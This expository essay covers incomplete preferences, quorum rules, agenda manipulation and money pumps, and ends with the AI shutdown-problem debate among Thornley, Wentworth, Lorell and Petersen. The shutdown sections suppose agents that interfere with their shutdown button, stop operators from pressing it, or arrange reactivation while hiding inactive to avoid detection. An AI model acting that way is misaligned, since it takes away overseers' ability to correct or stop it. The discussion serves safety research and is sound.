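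The coin-tossing agent can end up with b after being offered b⁺, even though the set of undominated options is path independent. Neither a nor b⁺ dominates the other, so both are in the set, and adding b leaves it unchanged because b⁺ dominates b. But the agent carries forward only one member of the set, and when that member is a, nothing in the next round rules out b. An agent could avoid this by keeping the whole set until the end and tossing its coin once, but that takes more than one memory cell.

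Path independence of the set also doesn't constrain probabilities, but Yildiz states a version that does. It requires the chance of choosing a from {a, b, b⁺} to equal the chance of choosing it from {a, b} multiplied by the chance of choosing it over b⁺. That product is 1/4, but the chance is 1/2 when the agent sees all three together, so the two ways of presenting the menu give different probabilities. A related limit applies to rules that respond to each menu with a weighted average of its options. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) cites a 1980 theorem by Kalai and Megiddo that no such rule can be both path independent and continuous.

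Coin tosses also shift the advantage from the first option to the last. In Yildiz's example, a listener chooses between any two recordings with equal chances and hears about two versions of a Beethoven symphony before a Debussy suite. The Debussy has to win only one toss, so its chance is 1/2, while each Beethoven has to win two and has a chance of 1/4. When a, b and c arrive in that order, an agent that keeps what it holds always ends up with a, while a coin-tossing agent ends up with c half the time. A supplier therefore has to know which kind of agent it faces to decide whether to show its product first or last.

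### Experiments with sequences

Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson ran an experiment in 2005 that closely follows the one-at-a-time procedure. Participants saw two products and kept one. In each of eight further rounds, they could swap it for a new product. At the end, they decided whether to buy the one they had. Rubinstein and Salant report, from correspondence with Liu, that about 14% of those who bought chose the first product and 18% the second.

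The first two products' combined share of 32% lies between the predictions of the two rules. If all ten products were incomparable, everyone who followed the default-keeping rule would end with one of the first two. With a coin toss in every round, only one person in 256 would. People with complete rankings who saw the products in random order would end with one of the first two 20% of the time. Appearing early therefore seems to have given products a moderate advantage, unless the early products were better. Incomplete preferences could explain this advantage, but so could attachment to the current choice or less attention to later rounds.

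Showing the products one at a time also seems to have made people more willing to buy. Yildiz reports that 45% of those who saw the products one at a time bought the one they selected, compared with 34% of those who saw all ten together. A supplier that sells the whole range might therefore prefer to show products in sequence, even if it doesn't care which one people choose.

Some evidence suggests that people stick with an earlier choice even when another option is objectively better. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, tested ways of dividing a large menu into smaller ones. The options were lotteries that could be ranked without knowing anyone's tastes, so keeping a worse one was a mistake rather than a result of incomplete preferences. When participants compared each new group of options with their favourite so far, they chose no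 better than when they saw everything at once, which Besedeš and colleagues attribute to status quo bias. Participants chose better in a tournament format.

Order can also affect how judges score options and which options people examine. Rubinstein and Salant note that the last few competitors in contests such as figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest have an advantage because judges tend to award more points as the event goes on. They also asked 131 participants in a survey at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with seven acceptable papers and time to read only three. The papers had arbitrary numbers, yet 79% said they would read the first and only 14% the fifth, so even an editor who could rank any two papers perfectly would usually miss the fifth.

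A supplier may also fail to impose its order. *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, a study of how the sequence of decisions affects what people buy, notes that sales presentations and advertising can influence but not set a buyer's decision process. Yildiz likewise suggests that people may rearrange a list in their heads, for example by grouping similar items or starting from one they already know. Someone who groups b with b⁺ before considering a would undo the split that made it possible for b to be chosen.

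Das (2026) argues in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* that online shops should present products in pairs, because buyers may overlook the best product on a crowded page. In his example, a buyer values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6, but notices only the tea and juice and takes the juice. A series of pairs would lead the buyer to coffee. The argument assumes that the buyer has a complete ranking, so any option that eliminates another is at least as good as the one it eliminates. The tournament that Besedeš and colleagues tested had the same advantage, since its lotteries had an objective order. If an agent's preferences have gaps, a can eliminate b⁺ without being better than b, and the agent can end up with b.

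## When most models, but not all, must agree

An agent that requires all its models to agree often has no preference between two options, and adding models can never create one. A designer may therefore settle for a *quorum rule*, under which option x *beats* option y when at least q of the n models score x higher, with q less than n. Suppose the agent still sees options one at a time, and swaps the option it holds for a new one only if the new one beats it.

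A quorum closes many gaps, but it can also create cycles. In the example with seven options, suppose a third model ranks a⁻ above b and b above a, and two of the three models must agree. Then a beats a⁻ (models 1 and 2), a⁻ beats b (models 1 and 3), and b beats a (models 2 and 3). If the agent holds a and the supplier offers it b and then a⁻, it accepts both swaps and ends with a⁻, which models 1 and 2 rank below a. If all three models had to agree, it would have kept a.

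### An order that leaves every model worse off

A supplier can do more damage with four options. In the next table, model 1 ranks the options x, w, y, z, model 2 ranks them y, z, x, w, and model 3 ranks them z, x, w, y. The quorum is two of the three models.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 8 | 8 | z |
| w | 2 | 0 | 1 | x, z |
| y | 1 | 10 | 0 | x, w |
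| z | 0 | 9 | 9 | y |

If the options arrive in the order x, z, y, w, the agent first swaps x for z, because models 2 and 3 score z higher. It then swaps z for y (models 1 and 2) and y for w (models 1 and 3). It ends with w, although every model scores x above w. Under unanimity, the agent would have kept x, and no model could have scored its final option below its default.

The quorum rule allows this because it counts models and ignores how much each score changes. Each swap raises two scores by one point and lowers the third by eight or more. If the models share a scale, the total falls from 24 to 18, then to 11, then to 3, so an agent that gave the models equal weight would refuse all three swaps.

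Only two of the 24 possible orders, (x, z, y, w) and (z, x, y, w), let the supplier sell w. Six lead to a sale of x, six to a sale of y and ten to a sale of z. Under unanimity, the supplier could sell x, y or z but never w.

Adding an option can make this steering possible. On the menu {x, w, y}, x beats both other options, so the agent takes x whatever the order. A supplier that wants to sell w can add z, which beats x and loses to y, and then show the four options in the order that ends with w. This works even if nobody wants z, although the agent holds it for one step.

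An agent that sees all four options at once has a different problem. Each option loses to another, so a rule that allows only unbeaten options rules out all four.

### How large the quorum must be

A large enough quorum rules out cycles. To see how large, suppose there is a cycle of k options, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In each of the k comparisons, at most n − q models fail to score the winner higher, so the whole cycle has at most k(n − q) such dissents. But every model must dissent at least once. If a model agreed with every comparison, its scores would fall at each step and yet return to where they started. The cycle therefore has at least n dissents, which gives

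n ≤ k(n − q), or q ≤ n(k − 1)/k.

A menu of m options has no cycle longer than m, and (k − 1)/k grows with k. Cycles are therefore impossible if

q > n(m − 1)/m.

For ten models, the bound gives these limits:

| Quorum | Largest menu on which cycles are impossible |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 2 options |
| 7 of 10 | 3 options |
| 8 of 10 | 4 options |
| 9 of 10 | 9 options |
| 10 of 10 | any number |

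The limits are exact, as an example with ten models, ten options and a quorum of nine shows. Model 1 ranks the options from 1 to 10, model 2 ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, and each later model moves one more option to the end. For each option from 1 to 9, nine models then rank it above the next option, and nine also rank option 10 above option 1. An agent that is safe on nine options can therefore become unsafe when the supplier adds a tenth.

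The bound comes from Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974). In *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, Greenberg (1979) proved that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for the menu to contain an unbeaten option whatever the voters' rankings. He derived this from a result about options that vary continuously, such as budgets. If the options form a closed and bounded convex set with k dimensions, and the n voters have continuous and convex preferences, an unbeaten option is guaranteed exactly when the quorum exceeds nk/(k + 1). The quorum must therefore exceed half the voters in one dimension, two-thirds in two, and three-quarters in three.

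These conditions cover the worst case, so an unbeaten option may exist for most preferences even with a lower quorum. Saari's *The Generic Existence of a Core for q-Rules* works out when unbeaten options exist outside highly contrived cases. This again depends on the number of dimensions, and Saari's exact values replace earlier bounds whose proofs contained an error.

Once a menu has as many options as there are models, unanimity is the only safe quorum. More elaborate rules, such as those that give some models more votes than others, also have a limit. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that when options outnumber voters, any rule that avoids cycles and satisfies the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions must give at least one voter a veto over some pairs of options. In an agent, at least one model can then block some comparisons alone, which is the kind of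 obstruction the quorum was meant to remove.

Avoiding cycles gives the agent limited protection. It can't end with an option that loses to one it held earlier, because that defeat and the swaps in between would form a cycle. But with nine options and a quorum of nine out of ten models, the agent can make eight swaps that each drop a different model below its starting score, and end with an option that eight of the ten models score below the default. With n models and a quorum of q, a supplier needs at least n/(n − q) swaps to put every model below its starting score. That is three swaps for a quorum of two out of three, as in the four-option example, and ten for a quorum of nine out of ten.

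A supplier can also exploit an option that the agent refused. Suppose nine of ten models must agree, and they rank options g, h, x and w as follows:

- model 1: g, h, x, w
- model 2: h, x, w, g
- models 3 to 10: x, w, g, h

There is no cycle, and x is the only unbeaten option. The supplier shows h first and then x. Only eight models score x above h, so the agent keeps h. It then swaps h for g and g for w, with nine models supporting each swap. It ends with w, although it was offered x and all ten models score x above w. The quorum rule allows this because it is not transitive. Here w beats g and g beats h, but w does not beat h. A designer who checks only for cycles would miss this case.

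### Leading a majority anywhere

If the supplier can invent options freely, simple majority voting may give it almost complete control. Richard McKelvey proved this in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). He assumed that options are points in a space of at least two dimensions, and each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. If every point loses to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

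For example, suppose three models have ideal points that form a triangle in a plane, and the agent holds some point P. The mirror image of P across the line through the ideal points of models 1 and 2 is exactly as far from each of those ideal points as P is. A point just short of the mirror image is closer to both, so the agent accepts it by two to one. The supplier then does the same with the other two sides of the triangle and keeps going round. Because the three lines don't meet at a single point, the repeated reflections carry the agent's option further and further away. Once it is further from all three ideal points than the supplier's target is, the supplier offers the target, and all three models favour the swap.

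McKelvey later extended the result from distance-based preferences to continuous preferences in general, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The remaining assumptions limit what a real supplier can do. The supplier must know the models well enough to find each step and be able to offer any point in the space, and the agent must judge each swap without considering what will come next. A shop with twelve products can't lead a buyer along an arbitrary path. A supplier that writes custom contracts or plans comes closer to McKelvey's conditions.

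Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested control of this kind on committees in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They paid each member according to the option the committee chose, and different members earned most from different options. The committees voted by majority on which part of the list to keep, rather than between pairs of options, repeating this until one option was left. Plott and Levine designed the divisions by assuming that some members would vote for the group containing their favourite, some against the group containing the option they liked least, and some for the group whose options paid them most on average. The committees mostly chose the option the design was meant to produce. There were few committees, so the experiments show that the method can work on people but not how reliably.

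### Which quorum leaves least to the order

*Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) compares every possible quorum under two procedures. In the *amendment procedure*, voters compare the first two options, then the winner with the third, and so on, as the agent does here. In the *successive procedure*, voters accept or reject each option in turn, and the first one they accept wins.

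Barberà and Gerber assume that voters look ahead, which changes the outcome in the four-option example. Suppose that at each step the agent counts how many models prefer the final result of swapping to the final result of not swapping. With the order x, z, y, w, it still swaps x for z. But swapping z for y would lead to w in the last round, and models 2 and 3 both score z above w, so the agent keeps z. Barberà and Gerber prove that when voters look ahead like this, the amendment procedure never selects an option that every voter ranks below another one, whatever the quorum. An agent can use this protection only if it knows which options are still to come and in what order.

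Under both procedures, the order makes no difference exactly when one option beats every other and none beats it. Simple majority voting meets this condition for more combinations of rankings than any other quorum, because beating every rival becomes harder as the quorum rises. Under unanimity, this condition requires every model to rank the same option first.

When the order does matter, no quorum is always best. Barberà and Gerber give an example in which two voters rank three options z, y, x, two rank them y, x, z, and one ranks them x, z, y. An agent that swaps one option at a time, without looking ahead, gives the same results as their strategic voters:

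| Quorum | Comparisons that reach the quorum | Options some order can select |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | y beats x, x beats z, z beats y | x, y, z |
| 4 of 5 | y beats x | y, z |
| 5 of 5 | none | x, y, z |

A quorum of three creates a cycle, and a quorum of five leaves every pair unranked, so in both cases the supplier can sell any of the options. A quorum of four eliminates x and avoids the cycle.

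When voters look ahead under the amendment procedure, whoever sets the order always has the widest choice under unanimity. The order-setter can then obtain every option that no other option dominates, including everything available with a lower quorum. This is not true for an agent that judges each swap on its own. In the four-option example, the supplier can sell such an agent three options under unanimity and all four with a quorum of two. A designer who lowers the quorum may reduce the number of options open to the supplier while letting in one that every model considers worse than another.

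The successive procedure gives the supplier at least as much power as the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. Under unanimity, it can even select a dominated option if the earlier option stands unless everyone prefers what would follow. In Barberà and Gerber's example, two voters rank three options z, y, x and one ranks them y, x, z. The options come up in the order x, z, y. If the voters passed over x, z would win, because not all of them prefer y to z. Not all of them prefer z to x either, so x stands, although all three prefer y to x.

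Legislatures use both procedures, though Horan notes in *Agendas in legislative decision-making* that many of their agendas fit neither exactly. He also points out that no agenda with more than two options can treat them all alike. Fixing the order in advance can prevent a supplier from choosing it, but some options will still have an advantage. Many legislatures fix the order this way. The Swiss parliament, for example, votes first on the proposals that differ least from each other. A supplier facing such a rule could still influence the order through the options it puts forward.

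### How often a suitable order exists

If some order produces a chosen winner, such an order is easy to calculate. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives fast methods for both procedures when voters use simple majorities and do not look ahead. For the amendment procedure, a supplier can work backwards from its target. It lists the options that the target beats, then the options that those beat, and so on until it finds no new ones. If the list covers the whole menu, the supplier shows the options in reverse, with the target last. In the four-option example, w beats y, y beats z and z beats x, which gives the order x, z, y, w. When every pair has a majority winner, this method finds a suitable order whenever one exists.

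Bredereck and colleagues looked for such orders in 135 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Of these, 108 had three or four options and the rest had between 7 and 242. For each set, they calculated the share of losing options that could win under a different order. With three or four options, the average was 0.0% for the amendment procedure and 15.7% for the successive procedure. With more options, the averages were 3.5% and 8.1%. So in most of these cases, the supplier of a losing option could not have won by changing the order.

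The figures are reassuring about simple majorities, but they are weaker evidence about agents with a high quorum. Bredereck and colleagues used only sets with an odd number of voters and complete rankings, so every pair had a winner. A quorum of nine out of ten leaves many pairs undecided, and on those pairs an agent keeps whatever it saw first. The options in these data were also fixed in advance, whereas a supplier might add one to create a cycle. Designers may choose models to represent conflicting concerns, which could make cycles more common than among voters with broadly similar outlooks.

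A supplier that knows only part of the voters' rankings faces a harder calculation. Bredereck and colleagues prove that deciding whether an option could still win is NP-complete under both procedures, so no known method solves every case quickly. Deciding whether an option is certain to win is similarly hard under the amendment procedure. But the difficulty grows mainly with the number of options, so it offers little protection against steering when the menu is short.

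### Filling gaps by following the majority

A designer may also want to fill gaps within individual models. When a model doesn't rank a pair of options, the obvious remedy is to give it the majority ranking from the other models. Botan, Rey and Terzopoulou, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, study groups that work this way. The group discusses one pair of options at a time, undecided members adopt the majority view, and everyone adds any other rankings needed to stay consistent. Ties go to the option named first in the pair.

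The order of discussion can then decide the outcome. Suppose model 1 ranks only x above y, model 2 ranks only y above z, and model 3 ranks only z above x. If x and y come first, all three models end up ranking x above y. Consistency then requires model 2 to rank x above z and model 3 to rank z above y. The pair y and z comes next and is tied one to one, so model 1 adopts y above z and must also rank x above z. Option x now beats y by three to none and z by two to one. By the same reasoning, y wins if the order is y and z, then z and x, and z wins if the order is z and x, then x and y.

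Botan and colleagues prove that, with five or more options, a suitable order can even turn an option that loses to every other into one that beats every other. This can happen because members must keep their rankings consistent as they adopt the group's views. For example, a member who ranks ℓ above a and x above w, and then accepts the group's view that a is better than x, must also rank ℓ above w, even though nobody has discussed that pair yet. The risk is smaller if each member's ranking consists of tiers, with gaps only inside a tier. Then an option that beats every other at the start still does so at the end, whatever the order. The worst effects were rare in Botan and colleagues' simulations.

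### Ranking all the options before choosing the menu

Both difficulties with order disappear if the agent combines its models into one complete and transitive ranking and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The supplier may still gain by adding or withholding options. In *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, Vannucci (2022) calls this manipulating an agenda's content, as distinct from its structure, which is the order of the options, and asks which ways of combining rankings resist it.

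Whether a rule resists manipulation depends on when people state their preferences. Vannucci shows that if a group settles the menu before ranking the options on it, security against manipulation is closely tied to Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. The only rule that meets both this condition and very weak requirements of fairness to options and members treats all options as equally good. If members instead rank every admissible option at the same time as they propose the menu, a large class of quota rules resists manipulation. Vannucci's proof assumes that members judge each possible result by how close it is to what they wanted.

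One rule in this class is the *Condorcet–Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that agrees with as many of the models' pairwise comparisons as possible. In the four-option example, it gives the ranking z, x, w, y. This agrees with 12 of the 18 comparisons and contradicts the majority only on y and z. An agent that fixed this ranking in advance would take z from the full menu, whatever order the options came in. The supplier could get the agent to take x by withholding z, but could get it to take w only by withholding both z and x.

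This method has two drawbacks. Vannucci notes that quota rules sometimes produce stalemates, in which the group ranks several options as equal even though every member prefers one of them to another. The agent must also know all the admissible options before anyone chooses the menu. If a supplier invents a new option afterwards, the agent must either ignore it or recalculate its ranking of the options. Under the Condorcet–Kemeny rule, adding an option can change how the old ones rank against each other.

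## Repeated exchanges and the memory of past offers

Many suppliers deal with the same agent repeatedly, and each exchange changes what the agent holds when the next offer arrives. Suppose an agent holds a and the supplier offers b in exchange. Neither option dominates the other, so an agent that follows undominated choice may accept. The supplier then offers a⁻ for b, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it does, it ends up with a⁻, which scores lower than a on both models, although neither swap went against its preferences.

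Philosophers and economists call such a series of trades a *money pump*, because the agent may end up with its original option, minus a fee. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses these pumps to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences.

### Permitted losses and forced ones

An agent that tosses a fair coin over each incomparable pair keeps a with probability 1/2, stops at b with probability 1/4, and ends with a⁻ with probability 1/4. Gustafsson calls a money pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. An agent with cyclic preferences may face a forcing pump, because it prefers each new option to the one it holds. The pump from a through b to a⁻ is non-forcing, since the agent may refuse either swap. Gustafsson concedes that this makes it a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent might accept b and then refuse a⁻,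 and the supplier would only have traded b for a.

An agent that tosses a new coin each time it hears the same offer is more likely to end up with a loss if the supplier repeats its offers. If the supplier makes each offer up to five times, the agent accepts b with probability 31/32, and then accepts a⁻ with the same probability. This raises the chance of a loss from 25% to about 94%. The chance stays at 25% for an agent that decides once between each pair of options and keeps to that decision.

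Gustafsson also tries to show that incomplete preferences can force a loss. He blames the first of the two swaps, because when the agent gave up b for a⁻, it could no longer have a and preferred neither of the remaining options to the other. He derives a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not risk ending up with something worse than an alternative it could have for certain if the choice cannot also lead to something better. An agent that follows this principle keeps a, which blocks the first pump.

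In another pump, however, precaution causes the loss. The agent holds a⁺, and the supplier offers a, a⁻, b⁺ and b in turn. The series ends when the agent accepts an offer. The agent knows all this in advance and predicts its own choices by reasoning backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | Refusing may lead to | What precaution implies |
|---|---|---|
| a | a⁻ or b⁺ | accept |
| a⁻ | b⁺ | either |
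| b⁺ | a⁺ or b | accept |
| b | a⁺ | either |

At the last offer, the agent might keep a⁺ or take b. Refusing b⁺ therefore risks getting b, which is worse, with no chance of anything better than b⁺, so the agent would accept b⁺. At the second offer, it might take either a⁻ or the b⁺ that comes next. Refusing a at the start therefore risks getting a⁻, so the agent accepts a, though it could have kept a⁺ by refusing four times. Gustafsson argues that if small payments never eliminate the preferential gaps, an exploiter could extend the series until the agent paid a large sum to end the exchanges.

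The argument assumes what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, which means that what an agent should do at any point depends only on the options still open to it. The online question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to his case against cyclic preferences on similar grounds. It points out that the agent in a standard pump treats each choice as its last, when it could examine the whole sequence.

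The result in the table reverses if the agent remembers past offers and refuses anything worse than an option it has turned down. By the time the supplier offers b, the agent has already turned down b⁺, so it refuses b and keeps a⁺. Refusing b⁺ is therefore safe, and so is refusing the two offers before it. If the agent refuses a at the start, it ends up with a⁺ or b⁺. Neither is worse than a, and a⁺ is better, so under precaution the agent now refuses a.

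Memory also helps where precaution can't. Suppose the agent must enter one of two shops, the first stocking a and b, and the second a⁻ and b⁺. If it chooses by coin toss in either shop, it has an even chance of taking something worse than an option in the other. An agent that remembers the other shop's stock avoids this by taking a in the first shop and b⁺ in the second. Gustafsson would object that an option the agent can no longer take is a sunk cost and should not affect its choice.

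### The gain that caution misses

A default-keeping agent avoids the loss without any memory, because it refuses b at the start. But it also misses a gain if the supplier would have offered a⁺ for b, since two swaps would have taken it from a to a⁺, which is better. A coin-tossing agent makes both swaps a quarter of the time.

Both routes begin with the same offer, so an agent that looks only at that offer cannot tell them apart. An agent that sees the whole route can apply the default-keeping rule to plans instead of single swaps. It then adopts the plan of swapping twice, because that plan ends with a⁺, which dominates a. Bewley stated his inertia assumption for plans, so applying it to one swap at a time gives a more short-sighted rule than his.

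### Why some researchers want AI agents with gaps

This missed gain is central to a debate about how to build AI agents that accept being turned off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the *shutdown problem* as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor force the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursue their objectives effectively. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a solution. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that capable agents would not keep them. The main claims are:

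1. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer one shutdown time to another, and will try to influence when it shuts down.
2. An agent with no preference between courses of events that differ in shutdown time lacks this motive.
3. If that agent keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, it will miss gains.
4. It can secure those gains by committing itself in advance to swaps that fill the gaps in its preferences.
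5. Capable agents will therefore end up with complete preferences, or will behave as if they had them.

Thornley defends the first two claims, and Wentworth and Lorell defend the other three. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's 2024 argument for the first claim. An agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it, and its chance of shutting down depends on which it does. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which options are available, and that it plans by reasoning backwards. He shows that such an agent acts on its preferences between the resulting lotteries, so it prevents shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on and causes shutdown if it thinks it would do better to be off.

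The second claim applies to the example if the agent shuts down early in every version of a and late in every version of b. The agent prefers a⁺ to a, and b⁺ to b, because it does its task better before shutting down. It has no preference between shutting down early and late. This gap removes a reason to interfere with the shutdown button, but an agent that may choose either a or b may still interfere. Thornley's proposal therefore adds conditions on how the agent chooses.

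### Commitments that fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a swap. Members may do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with a or b. If it starts with a, the supplier will offer b, and if it starts with b, the supplier will offer a⁺. The agent must choose a plan before it knows which option it will start with.

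| Plan | Possible results, equally likely | Expected scores | Complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | a, b | 6, 5.5 | none |
| Swap a for b only | b, b | 4, 8 | b, a⁺, a |
| Swap b for a⁺ only | a, a⁺ | 8.5, 3 | a⁺, a, b |
| Accept both swaps | b, a⁺ | 6.5, 5.5 | a⁺, b, a |

An agent that applies the default-keeping rule to one swap at a time refuses both. Accepting both would leave the chance of b at one half and replace a with a⁺, which is better under model 1 and no worse under any other model. This comparison doesn't require a common scale across models, because the only change is from a to a⁺, which dominates it.

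The agent may need to adjust how often it accepts each swap. Suppose it has a two-thirds chance of starting with a and a one-third chance of starting with b. Accepting every swap would make b more likely than before, which might be worse under model 1. The agent can instead swap a for b half the time and always swap b for a⁺, so that it ends with a, b or a⁺ with equal probability. Compared with refusing every swap, this moves a third of the probability from a to a⁺ and leaves the chance of b unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps of this kind can generally improve their prospects in this way, and that only preferences equivalent to a utility function are therefore stable.

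This would be a serious problem for shutdown. The agent avoids an early shutdown when it swaps a for b, and causes one when it swaps b for a⁺. If it accepts both swaps, it interferes with the button whichever option it starts with, even though it never acquired a preference about shutdown for its own sake.

### The Caprice Rule

In reply, Thornley first questions the step from losses to complete preferences. He notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, while people in AI safety use them to predict that sufficiently advanced agents will have such preferences. Both conclusions need substantive assumptions. Thornley thinks a crucial one is probably false, namely that the agent will not follow a policy of avoiding anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

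He calls a rule that includes this policy the *Caprice Rule*. The agent may take any option as long as nothing else on the menu is better and it hasn't previously turned down something better. After swapping a for b, it can't accept a⁻, because it has given up a, which is better than a⁻. It can still choose freely between incomparable options and avoid the loss.

Gustafsson's point about sunk costs is an objection to the rule as a requirement of rationality. It is a much weaker objection to the rule as a prediction of how agents will behave, because a designer can give an agent a memory whether or not rationality demands one. The rule is less successful at preventing missed gains. An agent that holds a and knows nothing of later offers may keep a, and it cannot learn that b leads to a⁺ by remembering past offers. It has to plan to find that route reliably.

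### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, by Sami Petersen, combines memory with planning. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit that. His rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality* (DSM), is meant to make agents with gaps opportunistic. At each point, the agent may follow a plan only if

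- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still open, and
- no acceptable plan that was open earlier is strictly better.

For the agent in the example, Richard Bradley's rule of strong maximality is the same as undominated choice. Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one acceptable option exactly when the preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next contains a strict preference. DSM's second condition only narrows the choice among plans that are already acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

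The next table compares four rules for an agent that starts with a. The supplier first offers b in exchange for a. If the agent accepts, the supplier then offers either a⁻ or a⁺ in exchange for b. The agent that follows DSM knows what the second offer will be.

| Rule | Second offer is a⁻ | Second offer is a⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Default-keeping, one swap at a time | a | a |
| Coin toss over each gap | a ½, b ¼, a⁻ ¼ | a ½, b ¼, a⁺ ¼ |
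| Caprice Rule with coin tosses, no planning | a ½, b ½ | a ½, b ¼, a⁺ ¼ |
| DSM | a or b | b or a⁺ |

Petersen examines three ways of carrying out plans. A *naive* agent looks ahead and chooses a plan at every step, without considering whether it will later change its mind. Under DSM, such an agent can reach every option that is strongly maximal in the full sequence, and no others. The same holds for gambles if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

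A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices by reasoning backwards. When it cannot predict which of several options it will take, it considers each possibility separately. This agent can still miss a better option if it follows strong maximality alone, but not if it follows DSM, even when the chance of an event depends on its later plans. A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer to deviate, so it needs no further protection.

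These results undermine the inference that an agent with incomplete preferences will pursue a dominated strategy. Petersen suggests that Wentworth and Lorell reached their conclusion by assuming an agent that keeps a default and looks only one step ahead. In the example with four plans, an agent following DSM rejects the wasteful plan of refusing both swaps without having to rank a against b, and may adopt any of the other three.

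### Whether the gaps survive

An agent whose preferences are formally incomplete might still behave, after enough choices, as if they were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling*, which he defines as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. In a part written with Eric Chen, he argues that it does not happen when the agent knows the structure of its decisions, including which events are uncertain. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may pick either. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but choosing water was also permissible.

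The argument is harder to apply when the agent doesn't know that further choices are coming. Petersen proves that if the later choices involve only options the agent already knew about, it remains free to choose among all those that were acceptable at the start. If new options appear, the agent can lose its freedom to choose between some incomparable options. Petersen puts a limit on this effect by sorting the options into *comparability classes*, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two from different classes. The agent is guaranteed to stay free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. The result assumes transitive preferences and no chance events, and holds however many choices the agent faces.

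The six options other than s form three classes: the versions of a, the versions of b, and c alone. The agent therefore remains free to choose among a⁺, b⁺ and c whenever all three are available. The theorem no longer applies if s is included, because s is comparable with every other option and would join all the classes into one.

Wentworth objected, in a comment on Petersen's article, that this removes the problem only by definition. The agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, trammelling still happens, but all of it at the start. In the shutdown case, the agent might choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Wentworth cares about what the agent does, so it matters little to him that another plan was also permissible.

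Petersen replied that following one plan does not give the agent complete preferences. An agent that took b from {a, a⁺, b} might take a⁺ if it faced the same menu again, so an observer who inferred a preference for b would make wrong predictions. He added that permissibility matters to Thornley's proposal because an agent that finds several shutdown times permissible does not mind shifting probability between them, and so has no reason of its own to manipulate the button. He agreed that this is not sufficient and that the proposal also needs its other conditions.

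The four plans show how Wentworth and Petersen can both be right. Each of the three plans that DSM permits fits a complete ranking, as Wentworth would expect, but the three rankings differ and the agent may adopt any of them, as Petersen says. All three plans include at least one swap between an early and a late shutdown. In this environment, the only plan that never interferes with the button is to refuse both swaps, and DSM rejects that plan as wasteful.

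Another commenter raised a similar objection using the route from a through b to a⁺. An agent that foresees this route must first choose b over a, although it can't compare them. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either b or a⁺, so neither has become mandatory. This is correct about the final results, but the first step is still forced. How much that matters depends on whether an agent can pass through one shutdown state on its way to a better version of another. The commenter imagined an agent that arranges to be reactivated, then lies inactive to avoid detection.

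Complete preferences could have produced any single series of choices that avoids dominated results. A further objection was that a designer might therefore as well build an agent with complete preferences. But an agent with incomplete preferences and its complete counterpart may choose differently from other menus, so the objection fails for a designer who cares about those choices too.

The exchange did not settle Wentworth's central question of whether a capable agent in a rich environment can keep a gap that shows up in its behaviour. Petersen had not yet worked out formally what happens when an agent follows both DSM and the rest of Thornley's principles. Later experiments have trained agents to choose at random between different shutdown times, but they have not tested whether this disposition survives a supplier that rewards the agent for crossing the gap.

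*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models shutdown as a signalling game. Each message pairs the human's preferences over acts with information about the context, and each act includes an instruction to shut down or not. The machine, which aims to satisfy human preferences, can stay on when told to shut down or shut down when told not to. One design requirement is that preferences over shutdown and preferences over the rest of the act should not depend on each other. An agent could meet this requirement and still prefer to stay on, so meeting it is not the same as having a preferential gap between early and late shutdown.

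### Turning the agent's memory against it

The memory that protects an agent from money pumps also gives the supplier a new way to steer it. Suppose the agent holds b and the supplier offers a⁺. The agent has no preference between them and turns down a⁺. The supplier then withdraws a⁺ and later offers a. The Caprice Rule forbids the agent to take a, because it has already turned down a⁺, which is better than a. The agent must keep b, although neither model's scores have changed and a and b are still incomparable.

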